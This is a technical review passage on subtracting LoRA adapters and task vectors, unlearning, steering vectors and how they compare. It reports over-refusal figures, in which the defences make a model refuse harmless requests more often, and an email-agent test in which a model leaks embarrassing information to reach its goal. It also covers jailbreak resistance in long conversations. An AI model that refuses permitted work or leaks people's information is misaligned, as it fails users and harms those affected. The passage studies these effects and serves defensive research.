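They ran the same test on (IA)³, a type of adapter that multiplies activations by trained numbers. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, so reversing the adapter means replacing each multiplier l with 2 − l. For example, 1.1 becomes 0.9. Flipping the sign of l instead raised perplexity to between 844 and 3 billion, depending on the strength. At two of the three strengths they tried, the toxic share was zero, but the model could no longer produce coherent language.

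### Removing an adapter and subtracting one

People use "subtracting an adapter" for two different operations. The first removes an adapter that the model already contains. The model's matrix is then W + BA, and subtracting BA restores W, apart from rounding, as long as nobody has changed the weights in the meantime. Hu, Shen and colleagues suggest using this to switch tasks quickly, by subtracting one adapter's BA and adding another's.

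Adapter subtraction here starts from the original matrix W, which never contained the adapter, and produces W − BA. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged and BA is the adapter from the table. For the input (1, 0), the original matrix gives (1, 0) and the adapted one gives (1, 2). Removing the adapter from the adapted matrix restores (1, 0), but subtracting it from the original matrix gives (1, −2), which neither matrix gives for this input. Ilharco and colleagues call this extrapolation, because the new weights lie on the line from the fine-tuned model through the original model, beyond the original.

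The difference matters for unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular material. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, mentions that adapters can be trained on the material to be forgotten and then "negated or removed". If the original model already knew the material, removing the adapter only restores a model that still knows it. Extrapolation might weaken that knowledge, but training doesn't guarantee this, because it lowered the loss at W + BA and never evaluated the model at W − BA.

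For the same input, subtracting an adapter changes a single matrix's output by exactly the opposite of what adding it would. That change then passes through later nonlinear layers and alters the inputs to their adapters. As an invented example, suppose an adapter at strength α changes an answer margin by gα + cα². Reversing the sign of α reverses only the first term. With g = 1 and c = 0.5, adding the adapter (α = 1) raises the margin by 1.5, while subtracting it (α = −1) lowers the margin by only 0.5. If c is 1 instead, adding the adapter raises the margin by 2 and subtracting it leaves the margin unchanged.

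Some experiments suggest that such curvature matters. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) compared CLIP models with linear approximations of them, which have only the first term. It reports that negation worked better in the approximations, although the approximations were less accurate when the researchers added task vectors.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence from 18 models, most of them instruction-tuned. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four traits and split what each adapter adds into a constant part, its output for an average input, and a part that varies with the input. The constant part alone kept 88 percent of the gain in the trait, and the varying part kept 33 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent, so the two effects don't simply add up. The experiment did not involve negation, but it suggests that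 negating a trait adapter would mostly mean subtracting the same vector at every token.

Raising an adapter above its trained strength also has uncertain effects. *LARA* (2026) tested a different kind of adapter, which adds corrections to the residual stream. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, perplexity moved steadily from the original model's value to the trained model's. Above 1, the models overshot. Performance degraded gently with a single module, but errors compounded when modules were stacked across several layers.

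### Negating an adapter trained on toxic text

Zhang and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with LoRA adapters. They trained a rank-8 adapter for GPT-2 Large on 32,464 comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, reversed its sign and added it to the original model. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model. For comparison, they did the same with full fine-tuning.

| Model | Texts rated as toxic | Perplexity |
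|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Toxic adapter added | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Toxic adapter subtracted | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| Full fine-tuning on toxic text | 50.2% | 16.46 |
| Full fine-tuning subtracted at strength 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |

Subtracting the adapter reduced the number of toxic texts from about 58 to 1. Both adding and subtracting it had the side effect of raising perplexity. The researchers suggest that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning because it changes fewer parameters and so disturbs unrelated abilities less.

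All 1,000 texts began with "I don't care if this is controversial". In one published continuation, the negated model changes the subject to an arts festival with a better environment for children. A toxicity classifier rates such a text as low in toxicity, so part of the improvement may come from changing the subject.

These results also depend on the strength chosen. Zhang and colleagues tried strengths up to 1 and used the largest one that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), which tests image models and the text model T5, similarly reports the lowest accuracy reached on the target task while keeping at least 95 percent of performance on a control task. Rules like these make methods easier to compare, but they protect only the ability that the control measures.

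### Difference adapters

An adapter trained on toxic comments also learns that comments are short, informal and often about politics. Subtracting it pushes the model away from these traits as well as from toxicity. To avoid this, the researcher can use a difference adapter. They train a control adapter on data that resemble the target data in everything except the behaviour of interest, and subtract it from the target adapter. Whatever both adapters have learned should cancel.

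The difference between two adapters of rank r is itself an adapter:

B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ = [B₁ −B₂] [A₁; A₂]

Placing B₁ and −B₂ side by side gives a matrix with 2r columns, and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives a matrix with 2r rows. The product of these two matrices is B₁A₁ − B₂A₂, so subtracting one adapter from the other requires no retraining or approximation. The result has rank at most 2r, with a lower rank if the adapters overlap and rank zero if they are identical.

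Suppose the first number in the output stands for style and the second for the target behaviour. Both adapters have A = [1 0]. The target adapter has B₁ = [1; 2], and the control adapter has B₂ = [1; 0]. For the input (1, 0), the target adapter adds (1, 2) and the control adapter adds (1, 0). Their difference adds (0, 2), which changes the target behaviour but not the style.

Suppose the control adapter reads the other input number, so that A₂ = [0 1]. For the input (1, 0), the difference still adds (1, 2), and nothing cancels. For the input (0, 1), it adds (−1, 0), which pushes the style in the opposite direction on an input for which the target adapter adds nothing. Cancellation works only if both adapters add the same thing for the same input. Similar data and identical starting values make this more likely, and Lowet and Kurzeja use both in their constitutional adapters, where the control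 is meant to cancel register and format.

Subtracting the A and B matrices separately gives a different result from subtracting their products. In the example where both adapters have A = [1 0], A₁ − A₂ is zero, so (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) is also zero and the target behaviour disappears along with the style. Zhang and colleagues' rule for adding adapters combines the A matrices and B matrices separately, which introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. These terms are harmless in a weighted average of two adapters with the same A. Zhang and colleagues usually started their adapters from the same random A, and found that different starting values made merging slightly less effective. Yang and colleagues describe a variant of LoRA that keeps A frozen at its random starting values. If two such adapters share A, their difference is (B₁ − B₂)A, which has rank at most r.

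Zhang and colleagues also subtracted the difference between two versions of an adapter for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA. They started from Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that makes LLaMA follow instructions, and trained it further on 26,792 instructions paired with toxic comments. Subtracting the original adapter from the further-trained one was supposed to isolate the toxicity. They then subtracted this difference from Alpaca-LoRA at strength 0.4.

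The original model gave 20 toxic responses to 100 toxic instructions, and the changed model gave 6. Neither gave any toxic responses to 100 ordinary instructions. The authors judged the helpfulness of the responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. On the toxic instructions, they preferred the changed model in 36 percent of cases and the original in 24 percent. On the ordinary ones, they preferred the original in 31 percent of cases and the changed model in 27 percent, with the rest tied. The edit therefore reduced toxicity with little visible loss of helpfulness, though the test was small.

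### Subtracting only part of an adapter

A separate control adapter is one way to protect shared abilities. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, instead tried to identify the shared part of the adapters geometrically. They trained an "expert" adapter for LLaMA 7B on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on false or toxic responses. The anti-expert must understand the instruction and produce coherent text to write a convincing false answer, so subtracting the whole adapter would damage those abilities too.

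Their method treats each row of the full product BA as a vector:

1. It scales the expert's row and the anti-expert's row to length 1 and adds them, which gives a direction halfway between the two.
2. It projects the anti-expert's row onto this direction and counts the projection as general ability.
3. It counts what remains of the anti-expert's row as the deficiency, and subtracts only this from the expert's row.

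For example, let the expert's row be (5, 0) and the anti-expert's (3, 4). The direction halfway between them points along (2, 1), and the projection of (3, 4) onto it is (4, 2), which leaves a remainder of (−1, 2). Subtracting the whole anti-expert at strength 1 gives (2, −4), reducing the expert's first entry from 5 to 2. Subtracting only the remainder gives (6, −2).

Subtracting the remainder has increased the expert's own component from 5 to 6. This happens whenever the two rows point in different directions, because the remainder is perpendicular to the halfway direction and therefore points partly against the expert. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a stronger expert adapter rather than from anything the method removed. Scaling up the expert alone would be the natural control.

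Hu, Li and colleagues trained two experts on the instruction sets Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 misleading questions, and toxicity on Zhang and colleagues' 200 instructions.

| Adapter | True and informative, Alpaca-GPT4 | True and informative, WizardLM | Toxic, Alpaca-GPT4 | Toxic, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 31.2% | 24.8% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
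| Whole anti-expert subtracted, best strength | 31.8% | 24.5% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Remainder subtracted, strength 1 | 33.5% | 24.7% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Remainder subtracted, best strength | 34.4% | 25.2% | 6.0% | 10.5% |

Subtracting the remainder did better than subtracting the whole anti-expert, but the size of the gain depended on the expert. With Alpaca-GPT4, the best setting gave about 26 more true and informative answers than the expert alone. With WizardLM, it gave about three more, too few to count as clear evidence. Subtracting the whole anti-expert did little to improve truthfulness with either expert, and with WizardLM it increased the number of toxic responses from 29 to 32 out of 200.

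Subtracting the whole anti-expert worked best at strengths of 0.2 to 0.4. Above 0.6, the text became repetitive. At 0.6, the model answered that a tortoise is faster than a hare in real life, then repeated itself for several paragraphs.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 still worked with an adapter subtracted at a strength of 1. This is probably because GPT-2 could write fluently without any adapter, whereas LLaMA's ability to follow instructions came from the expert, and the anti-expert had learned much the same ability. An adapter like that doesn't meet the condition in *SoK*, because it is neither irrelevant nor opposed to what the model should keep.

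### Negation in work of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on negation in language models concerns unlearning, and it modifies the method in several ways. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a version that fine-tunes the model on the unwanted material until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting weight change at strength 1. The overfitting is meant to make the model's knowledge of the material stand out in the weights.

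A single training run also leaves accidental changes in the weights. *SoK* describes a method by Kim and colleagues that tries to filter these out. They fine-tune several models on the same material with different training settings, keep only the entries whose sign agrees across all the task vectors, and subtract the result. This resembles the way CAA averages over many pairs.

In theory, negation is less likely than gradient ascent to erase too much. Gradient ascent increases a loss with no upper limit, so it can continue until the model collapses, as happened with GPT-2. Negation first minimises a loss that has a lower limit, then takes a single step of fixed size in the opposite direction. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) bases this argument on its proof that this task vector method converges.

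The same paper warns that the advantage shrinks each time a developer has to remove new material. The small losses of general ability add up, and each later subtraction starts from a model whose weights earlier subtractions have already changed.

*MAAT* (2026) aims to remove some of the knowledge a model has gained from an adapter. Removing the whole adapter would restore the original model but also delete everything else the adapter had learned. In the first two of its three phases, MAAT therefore applies gradient ascent to the unwanted material, prunes the adapters in the MLP layers, and subtracts a scaled task vector restricted to the dimensions that score highest for that material. As a baseline, the paper subtracts the full task vector at strength 1. A language model judges whether each response contains the correct answer, separately for facts to be forgotten and facts to be kept.

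## How are the two methods related, and which changes behaviour more?

Steering edits activations and an adapter edits weights, but in one simple case they do the same thing. Take a rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the last matrix of the attention part or of the MLP. Call this matrix W and its input for one token x. The adapter consists of a column b and a row aᵀ (the ᵀ marks a vector written as a row), and the adapted matrix produces

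(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x)b

The original model adds Wx to the stream, and the adapter also adds the vector b multiplied by the number a · x. The adapter is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. An adapter of rank r adds r such vectors, each with its own strength.

If a · x is nearly the same for every token, the adapter does what a constant steering vector does. Suppose two adapters share b = (2, 1) but have different rows a:

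| Token | a · x, adapter 1 | Vector added | a · x, adapter 2 | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | (2, 1) | −1 | (−2, −1) |
| 2 | 0.9 | (1.8, 0.9) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 1.1 | (2.2, 1.1) | 4 | (8, 4) |

Both adapters add (2, 1) on average, but that constant vector is a good substitute for adapter 1 and a bad one for adapter 2. The difference also matters for subtraction, because subtracting adapter 2 moves the first token's activation towards b by adding (2, 1) and moves the third token's away from b by adding (−8, −4). The trait adapters in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* were more like adapter 1, since their constant part kept most of the gain.

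Heyman and Vandeputte's gated vector has a similar form, but the gate's value replaces a · x. This value is never negative, so it cannot reverse the vector.

### Ablation as a change in the weights

Directional ablation also has an exact counterpart in the weights. Removing the component along a direction d from the output Wx gives

Wx − d(d · Wx) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Replacing W by (I − ddᵀ)W therefore has the same effect as ablating d from this output on every pass.

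For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let d = (0.6, 0.8). For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 1), and its component along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d leaves (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix has the rows (0.8, −0.32) and (−0.6, 0.24) and gives the same result for this input.

The change in the weights is −d(dᵀW), which is a rank-1 adapter with b = −d and aᵀ = dᵀW. For each token, the adapter's strength equals the component along d that it cancels. Computing the adapter requires only W and d, with no training.

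The edit affects only what one matrix writes to the stream. To match ablation at every point in the stream, a researcher has to edit any constant terms the model adds and every matrix that writes to the stream, including the lookup table for tokens. The match is exact only if the model adds the outputs to the stream directly. Some models normalise them first, which can bring back a component along d.

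### Where the equivalence ends

One difference is that CAA adds its vector only after the prompt, whereas changed weights act on the prompt too. An ordinary adapter could imitate CAA only if a · x were zero for every prompt token.

Adapters in several layers also interact, because an earlier adapter changes the activations that reach a later one and so changes how strongly the later one acts. If a researcher records how much the adapters shift the residual stream at layers 10 and 20, then adds both shifts as steering vectors, part of the effect is counted twice. The shift at layer 20 already includes the effects of the shift at layer 10.

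Many adapters act on matrices that do not write to the stream, such as the query and key matrices in attention. These matrices determine which earlier tokens a token draws on. An adapter there changes the mixture of information that attention passes on, and no fixed b describes the result.

The MLP adds a nonlinearity. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely steering can imitate fine-tuning there. In most current models, the MLP computes

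MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If steering adds a small Δh to the input, W_g h changes by W_g Δh and W_u h by W_u Δh. Fine-tuning changes the same two quantities by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h, so both kinds of change enter the formula in the same places. But fine-tuning can also change W_d, which adds the term (ΔW_d)m. Steering before the MLP adds no matching term, but steering after it can. The argument holds only to first order, meaning it ignores squares and products of small changes.

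Adila and colleagues recommend steering even later, after the layer adds the MLP's output back to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the layer's whole output, so steering the MLP alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes.

Steering at this later point and fine-tuning can each make changes that the other cannot. Suppose a layer turns a number x into x + ReLU(x), so that 3 becomes 6 and −3 stays −3. Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix gives x + k × ReLU(x), which can change the result for 3 but not for −3. Steering that multiplies the layer's output by a number changes both results by the same factor. Setting the two results independently requires both methods.

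Like the steering in this example, the method that Adila and colleagues mainly tested multiplies the activation. It adds W₂W₁h to the activation h after every layer, where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices, so the added vector depends on the input. On six benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics, the average accuracy in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters stayed within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a slightly larger gap of 0.4 to 1.5 percent.

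On the two 1-billion-parameter models, LoRA scored 2.2 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, while this steering method scored 0.2 and 0.7 points below it. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while steering scored 0.9 points below it. Steering therefore wasn't consistently better than LoRA, although it used about a tenth as many trained parameters.

Adila and colleagues also trained a constant vector for each layer, the same for every input. On average, these vectors scored roughly 2 to 5 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. So on these benchmarks, varying the strength with the input brought a fairly small improvement over a well-trained constant vector.

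A further experiment suggests that the two methods tend to find the same solution. When the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and a steering module together, both learned to change the model's activations in similar directions, and the pair performed barely better than either alone. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular sometimes helped. For example, it raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 22.8 to 24.4 percent.

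### An adapter that learned a single vector

In one experiment, an adapter learned little more than a constant vector. Researchers trained adapters for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 288 questions with a safe and a risky option, such as a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. Some adapters were trained to choose the risky option and others the safe one. Rank-4 adapters in all layers reached about 97 percent accuracy on held-out questions. An adapter in a single layer also worked if it was placed between about layers 18 and 28 of the model's 48.

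The researchers then examined an adapter on the MLP of layer 22. They ran a passage about poetry through the model with and without the adapter, and compared the MLP's outputs at each of about 90 tokens. Except at the first token, the differences had pairwise cosine similarities close to 1, so the adapter changed the output in essentially one direction, although it could have changed it in four. This happened even though the passage involved no choice between risks.

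Cosine similarity ignores length, so this comparison alone does not show that the strength was constant. But the researchers also trained a single vector in place of the adapter, and it scored higher on the held-out questions than the layer-22 adapter, so a constant vector was enough for this task. The trained vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one the adapter had learned, so quite different directions can produce the same choices.

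Adding the same vector to every prompt can still produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. The researchers trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option if the prompt contained a certain phrase and the safe option otherwise, and this worked for some phrases. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the last token attends to. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the original attention queries in all the later layers.

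These results are preliminary and come from one model, and most concern single-letter answers. Longer or more varied behaviour might need more than one direction.

### Turning an adapter into a vector

If an adapter acts much like a vector, a researcher can train the adapter first and then extract a vector from it. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, did this for styles of writing:

1. They trained a LoRA adapter to separate texts in one style from texts in another.
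2. They ran the same text through the model with and without the adapter and recorded how the MLP outputs differed, averaged over the response.
3. They kept the eight directions along which these differences varied most and combined the differences with a geometric median, a kind of average that outliers affect less than they affect a mean.

Both runs use the same text, so its content largely cancels when their activations are subtracted. Subtracting activations for two different texts removes the content only if the texts match closely in everything but style, and such pairs take a lot of work to write.

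Wang and colleagues compared their vector with a method that interpolates between LoRA adapters, using scores out of 10. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards simple explanations lowered the difficulty score to 1.92, compared with 2.96 for the interpolated adapters. But the vector's answers scored lower for fluency (6.58 against 9.29) and scientific accuracy (4.06 against 7.26). The vector also changed difficulty more when steering towards complex explanations (7.22 against 6.63), this time with similar fluency and a smaller loss of accuracy.

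Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive the vector with calculus instead. They multiply the adapter by a strength s, so that the activation h at a chosen layer becomes a function of s. For small s,

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s × h′(0)

Kunda and colleagues use the derivative h′(0) as the steering vector, averaging it over many prompts because it differs between them. This approximation has two sources of error. First, the activation follows a curve rather than a straight line as the strength s grows. This error is roughly proportional to s², so halving s cuts it to about a quarter. Second, averaging discards the variation in h′(0) between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove upper bounds for both errors.

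They tested the method on three styles in three models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each style, they trained a rank-8 adapter on about 10,000 conversations and used a classifier to check whether the model's answers had that style. Each percentage below is an average over the models and over all combinations of styles that include the given style.

| Style | Adapters, all layers | Vectors from the same adapters, one layer | CAA, one layer |
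|---|---|---|---|
| Overcomplicated analogies | 74.2% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Bullet points | 94.3% | 63.5% | 42.9% |
| Archaic, elaborate language | 66.1% | 44.2% | 37.3% |
| Average | 78.2% | 42.6% | 27.4% |

The adapters changed behaviour far more than any vector did, but they acted in every layer, while each vector acted in only one. The table therefore does not show how much of the gap comes from the approximation and how much from acting in a single layer. The gap was largest for analogies, perhaps because they require planning the content of an answer and not just its wording or layout.

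The vectors' advantage over other steering methods also came almost entirely from one model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they averaged 55.4 percent, compared with 25.4 percent for the best alternative. The figures were 40.7 and 39.2 percent in Mistral 7B, and 31.8 and 31.3 percent in Gemma 4 E2B. Kunda and colleagues also developed a way to combine adapters that reduces both errors. It raised the overall average from 42.6 to 46.4 percent, again mostly because of Qwen.

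### Preference and utility

A researcher can always increase the strength of either method, so comparing how much they change behaviour requires accounting for the damage each one does. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat steering, LoRA and the fine-tuning of selected weights as one kind of operation, in which a control signal changes the weights while the model runs. They split the effect into preference, the tendency towards the target concept, and utility, the tendency to produce coherent text that does the task. They measure both in log-odds, using pairs of examples with opposite polarity.

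For all the methods, stronger control raised preference and lowered utility. Xu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the activations from which a model can produce valid text lie in a limited region, which they call a manifold. Moving an activation along the concept's direction raises preference, and utility falls mainly when the move takes the activation out of that region.

Comparing the methods at a single strength can therefore mislead, since one may look stronger only because its strength was set higher. It is fairer to compare preference at equal loss of utility, or to use a score that penalises the loss.

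### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used such a score to compare prompting, fine-tuning, LoRA and several kinds of steering vector. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and another 72 responses served as negative examples.

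Each method was then tested on steering the model's answers to ten new instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score 0, so a method that forces the concept into every sentence but ignores the instruction scores 0.

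Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every steering vector. They chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and measured the score on the other five. They made no such adjustment for prompting or the fine-tuning methods, including LoRA.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
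| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.04 | 0.02 |

These figures average the two layers in each model. Full fine-tuning was expensive, so Wu and colleagues tested it on only 20 concepts.

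LoRA scored about two and a half times as high as the mean-difference vector, even though only the vector had its strength tuned. Prompting scored higher than LoRA in the larger model. How the direction was found mattered at least as much as whether the method changed weights or activations. LoReFT changes activations and beat LoRA in both models, and ReFT-r1, which changes activations along a single direction, came close to LoRA.

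Trained vectors did not always steer well. Wu and colleagues' other trained vector came last, although plain trained vectors did well in the experiments by Adila and colleagues and by Sinii and colleagues. Those experiments kept the vectors at the scale that training produced, whereas Wu and colleagues multiplied theirs by a range of strengths, which may explain some of the difference. A vector that detects a concept well can also steer poorly. The probe detected concepts about as well as the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.942, but steering with its weights worked less than half as well as steering with the mean difference.

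With every steering method, the models followed the instructions less well as the strength increased, which fits the trade-off that Xu and colleagues describe. In the earlier layer of each model, the concept's score also fell after an initial rise, so increasing a weak vector's strength did not always increase its effect.

The only change AxBench tests is adding a concept to a model's answers. Its concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which tend to concern particular words more than broad behaviours. A method that is good at adding the Golden Gate Bridge to answers might therefore not be good at making a model less flattering. AxBench also does not test adapter subtraction.

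### Adapters and gated vectors trained on the same texts

Lowet and Kurzeja provide a closer comparison because they trained their constitutional adapters in two forms on the same documents. One was a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the attention output matrices, which write to the residual stream. In the main model, Qwen3.5-4B, only 8 of the 32 layers have these matrices. The other was a gated steering vector in every layer. Each form had at most about 200,000 trained parameters.

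They trained each form once on about 18,000 documents based on the ethical principles and once on a similar number of control documents about careful work, then subtracted the control version from the ethical-principles version. For the gated vectors, the code computes both vectors from the same activation and adds their difference. None of the documents contained a harmful request or an attack on a model's safeguards.

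Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether these interventions stopped the model from giving harmful answers under attack. As baselines, they used two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one about safety and one summarising the ethical principles. They also used a mean-difference vector, built from harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. The table gives changes in percentage points from the undefended model, averaged over attacks and, for the trained interventions, over three training runs.

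| Intervention | Attacks resisted, one message | Attacks resisted, long conversation | Coding tasks passed | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference adapter | +31 | +30 | −21 | −14 |
| Difference of gated vectors | +23 | +30 | −8 | −13 |
| Principles adapter alone | +32 | +14 | −24 | −18 |
| Principles gated vector alone | +26 | +16 | −10 | −29 |
| Control adapter alone | −13 | +3 | −7 | −10 |
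| Control gated vector alone | −22 | +4 | −8 | −33 |
| Mean-difference vector | +24 | +8 | −2 | −1 |
| Safety prompt | +22 | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Principles prompt | +23 | +2 | −1 | −7 |

Without a defence, 35 percent of single-message attacks and 97 percent of attacks spread over a long conversation succeeded. Against single-message attacks, a prompt protected the model about as well as the difference of gated vectors, and the difference adapter did somewhat better. In long conversations, both difference methods did far better than prompting or the mean-difference vector, although about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

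Prompts may become less effective as the conversation grows because the model uses them through attention, and they make up a shrinking share of the text. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by inserting up to 65,536 tokens from an old book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. The prompts protected less and less, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them. The adapters and vectors, which act on every token, continued to protect the model.

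The adapter and the gated vectors were equally effective in long conversations. The adapter did better against single messages, but it reduced coding ability much more. The undefended model passed 46 percent of the coding tasks. The adapter lowered that by 21 points, or nearly half, while the gated vectors lowered it by about a sixth. Tool use fell by similar amounts from 78 percent. Knowledge and mathematics fell by only about 2 to 5 points.

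Both difference methods also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, by about 14 points on average across two sets of requests. The mean-difference vector caused a similar increase, and prompting a somewhat smaller one. The increase varied a good deal between training runs. On one set, the three difference adapters raised refusals by 7, 16 and 35 points.

Varying the strength makes it possible to compare the methods at the same rate of unnecessary refusals. In long conversations, the model resisted more attacks with the difference adapter than with the mean-difference vector at any given rate. It resisted more with the gated vectors only at a strength of 1 or above, where they also caused more refusals.

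This doesn't show that adapters are inherently better than steering vectors. The mean-difference vector needed no training and used only 128 prompts of each kind, plus 32 to select the layer and token. The difference adapter required training on two sets of documents, each with about 45 million tokens, for up to 16 passes. The gated vectors used the same documents as the adapter, so comparing those two is a better test of whether changing weights works better than changing activations. Neither was clearly ahead in that comparison.

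The control model was trained on documents about careful work and should ideally have kept its safeguards, but both control versions made it easier to attack with a single message. One explanation is that the control had learned the opposite of refusal, in which case subtracting it would push the model towards refusing. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by applying the control versions with the opposite sign, which also weakened the safeguards and made the model more compliant. The control vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the mean-difference vector for refusal.

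If the effect were linear, reversing the sign would have reversed it. A curved effect, such as the invented gα + cα² for the answer margin, can go in the same direction under both signs. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that both versions learn the style of synthetic documents, which moves the model away from its normal state, and that subtraction removes this shared shift. The results from long conversations fit this explanation, because the difference did better than the principles version alone, while the control version did little by itself. Subtraction didn't improve results against single messages.

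In one test, the model acts as an email agent and can leak embarrassing information to reach its goal. The undefended model leaked in 39 percent of cases, and both difference methods almost eliminated leaking. But the control gated vectors also reduced it by 24 points, even though their documents contained nothing about ethics. The test counts a leak only if the model makes the necessary tool call, and these vectors had cut correct tool calls by 33 points, so some of the apparent improvement may be a loss of ability. The control adapters, which damaged tool use less, had almost no effect on leaking.

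All of these figures come from Qwen3.5-4B. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested three other models of up to 8 billion parameters, with one training run each. The effects were in the same general direction but somewhat smaller and more variable.

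## How reliably do steering vectors shift answers?

In the first tests of CAA, Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat on multiple-choice questions about how an AI assistant behaves, and the average answer moved in the intended direction. Braun reports that other early successes also came from multiple-choice benchmarks and simplified tasks.

Tan and colleagues then examined the effect on individual questions. Some behaviours responded well to steering and others hardly at all. Even when a behaviour responded on average, the vector did little on some questions and shifted the answers to others in the wrong direction. Vectors also worked unreliably on prompts that differed from the ones used to build them.

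An average can hide such reversals. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the answer margin, and a vector raises it by 1.0 on seven questions out of ten but lowers it by 0.8 on the other three. The average change is +0.46, the same as if the vector had raised every margin by 0.46.

### The same method in other models

Most early studies used only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test CAA. Two of their methods were function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced, and the closely related task vectors. (These are activations and have nothing to do with the weight changes of the same name.)

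A function vector is the sum of the outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector is a single activation. To get a task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt with five worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, and record the activation at one layer. They then run the model on a prompt without examples and replace the activation at the same layer with the recorded one. Either vector should make the model do the task as if it had seen the examples, so Da Silva and colleagues compared the model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples.

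They used 11 tasks: giving antonyms, past tenses, and capital cities, and translating single words between English and four other languages in both directions. For each model and task, they tried every layer. For function vectors, they also tried from 2 to 1,024 attention heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which steering reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

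| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the default settings, function vectors came close to the accuracy models reached with five examples in only a fifth of cases. A full search over settings raised this to about half, but in 24 percent of cases no setting recovered even half of that accuracy. These figures overstate the effect of steering, because the researchers took the highest score over all the settings and did not subtract the accuracy models already had without examples or a vector.

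The right settings differed from model to model. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues needed only 10 attention heads. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues used 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The best layer also varied widely, and in some models no layer worked. Models with further training after pre-training responded better to function vectors than their base versions, but worse to task vectors. Size helped with task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more.

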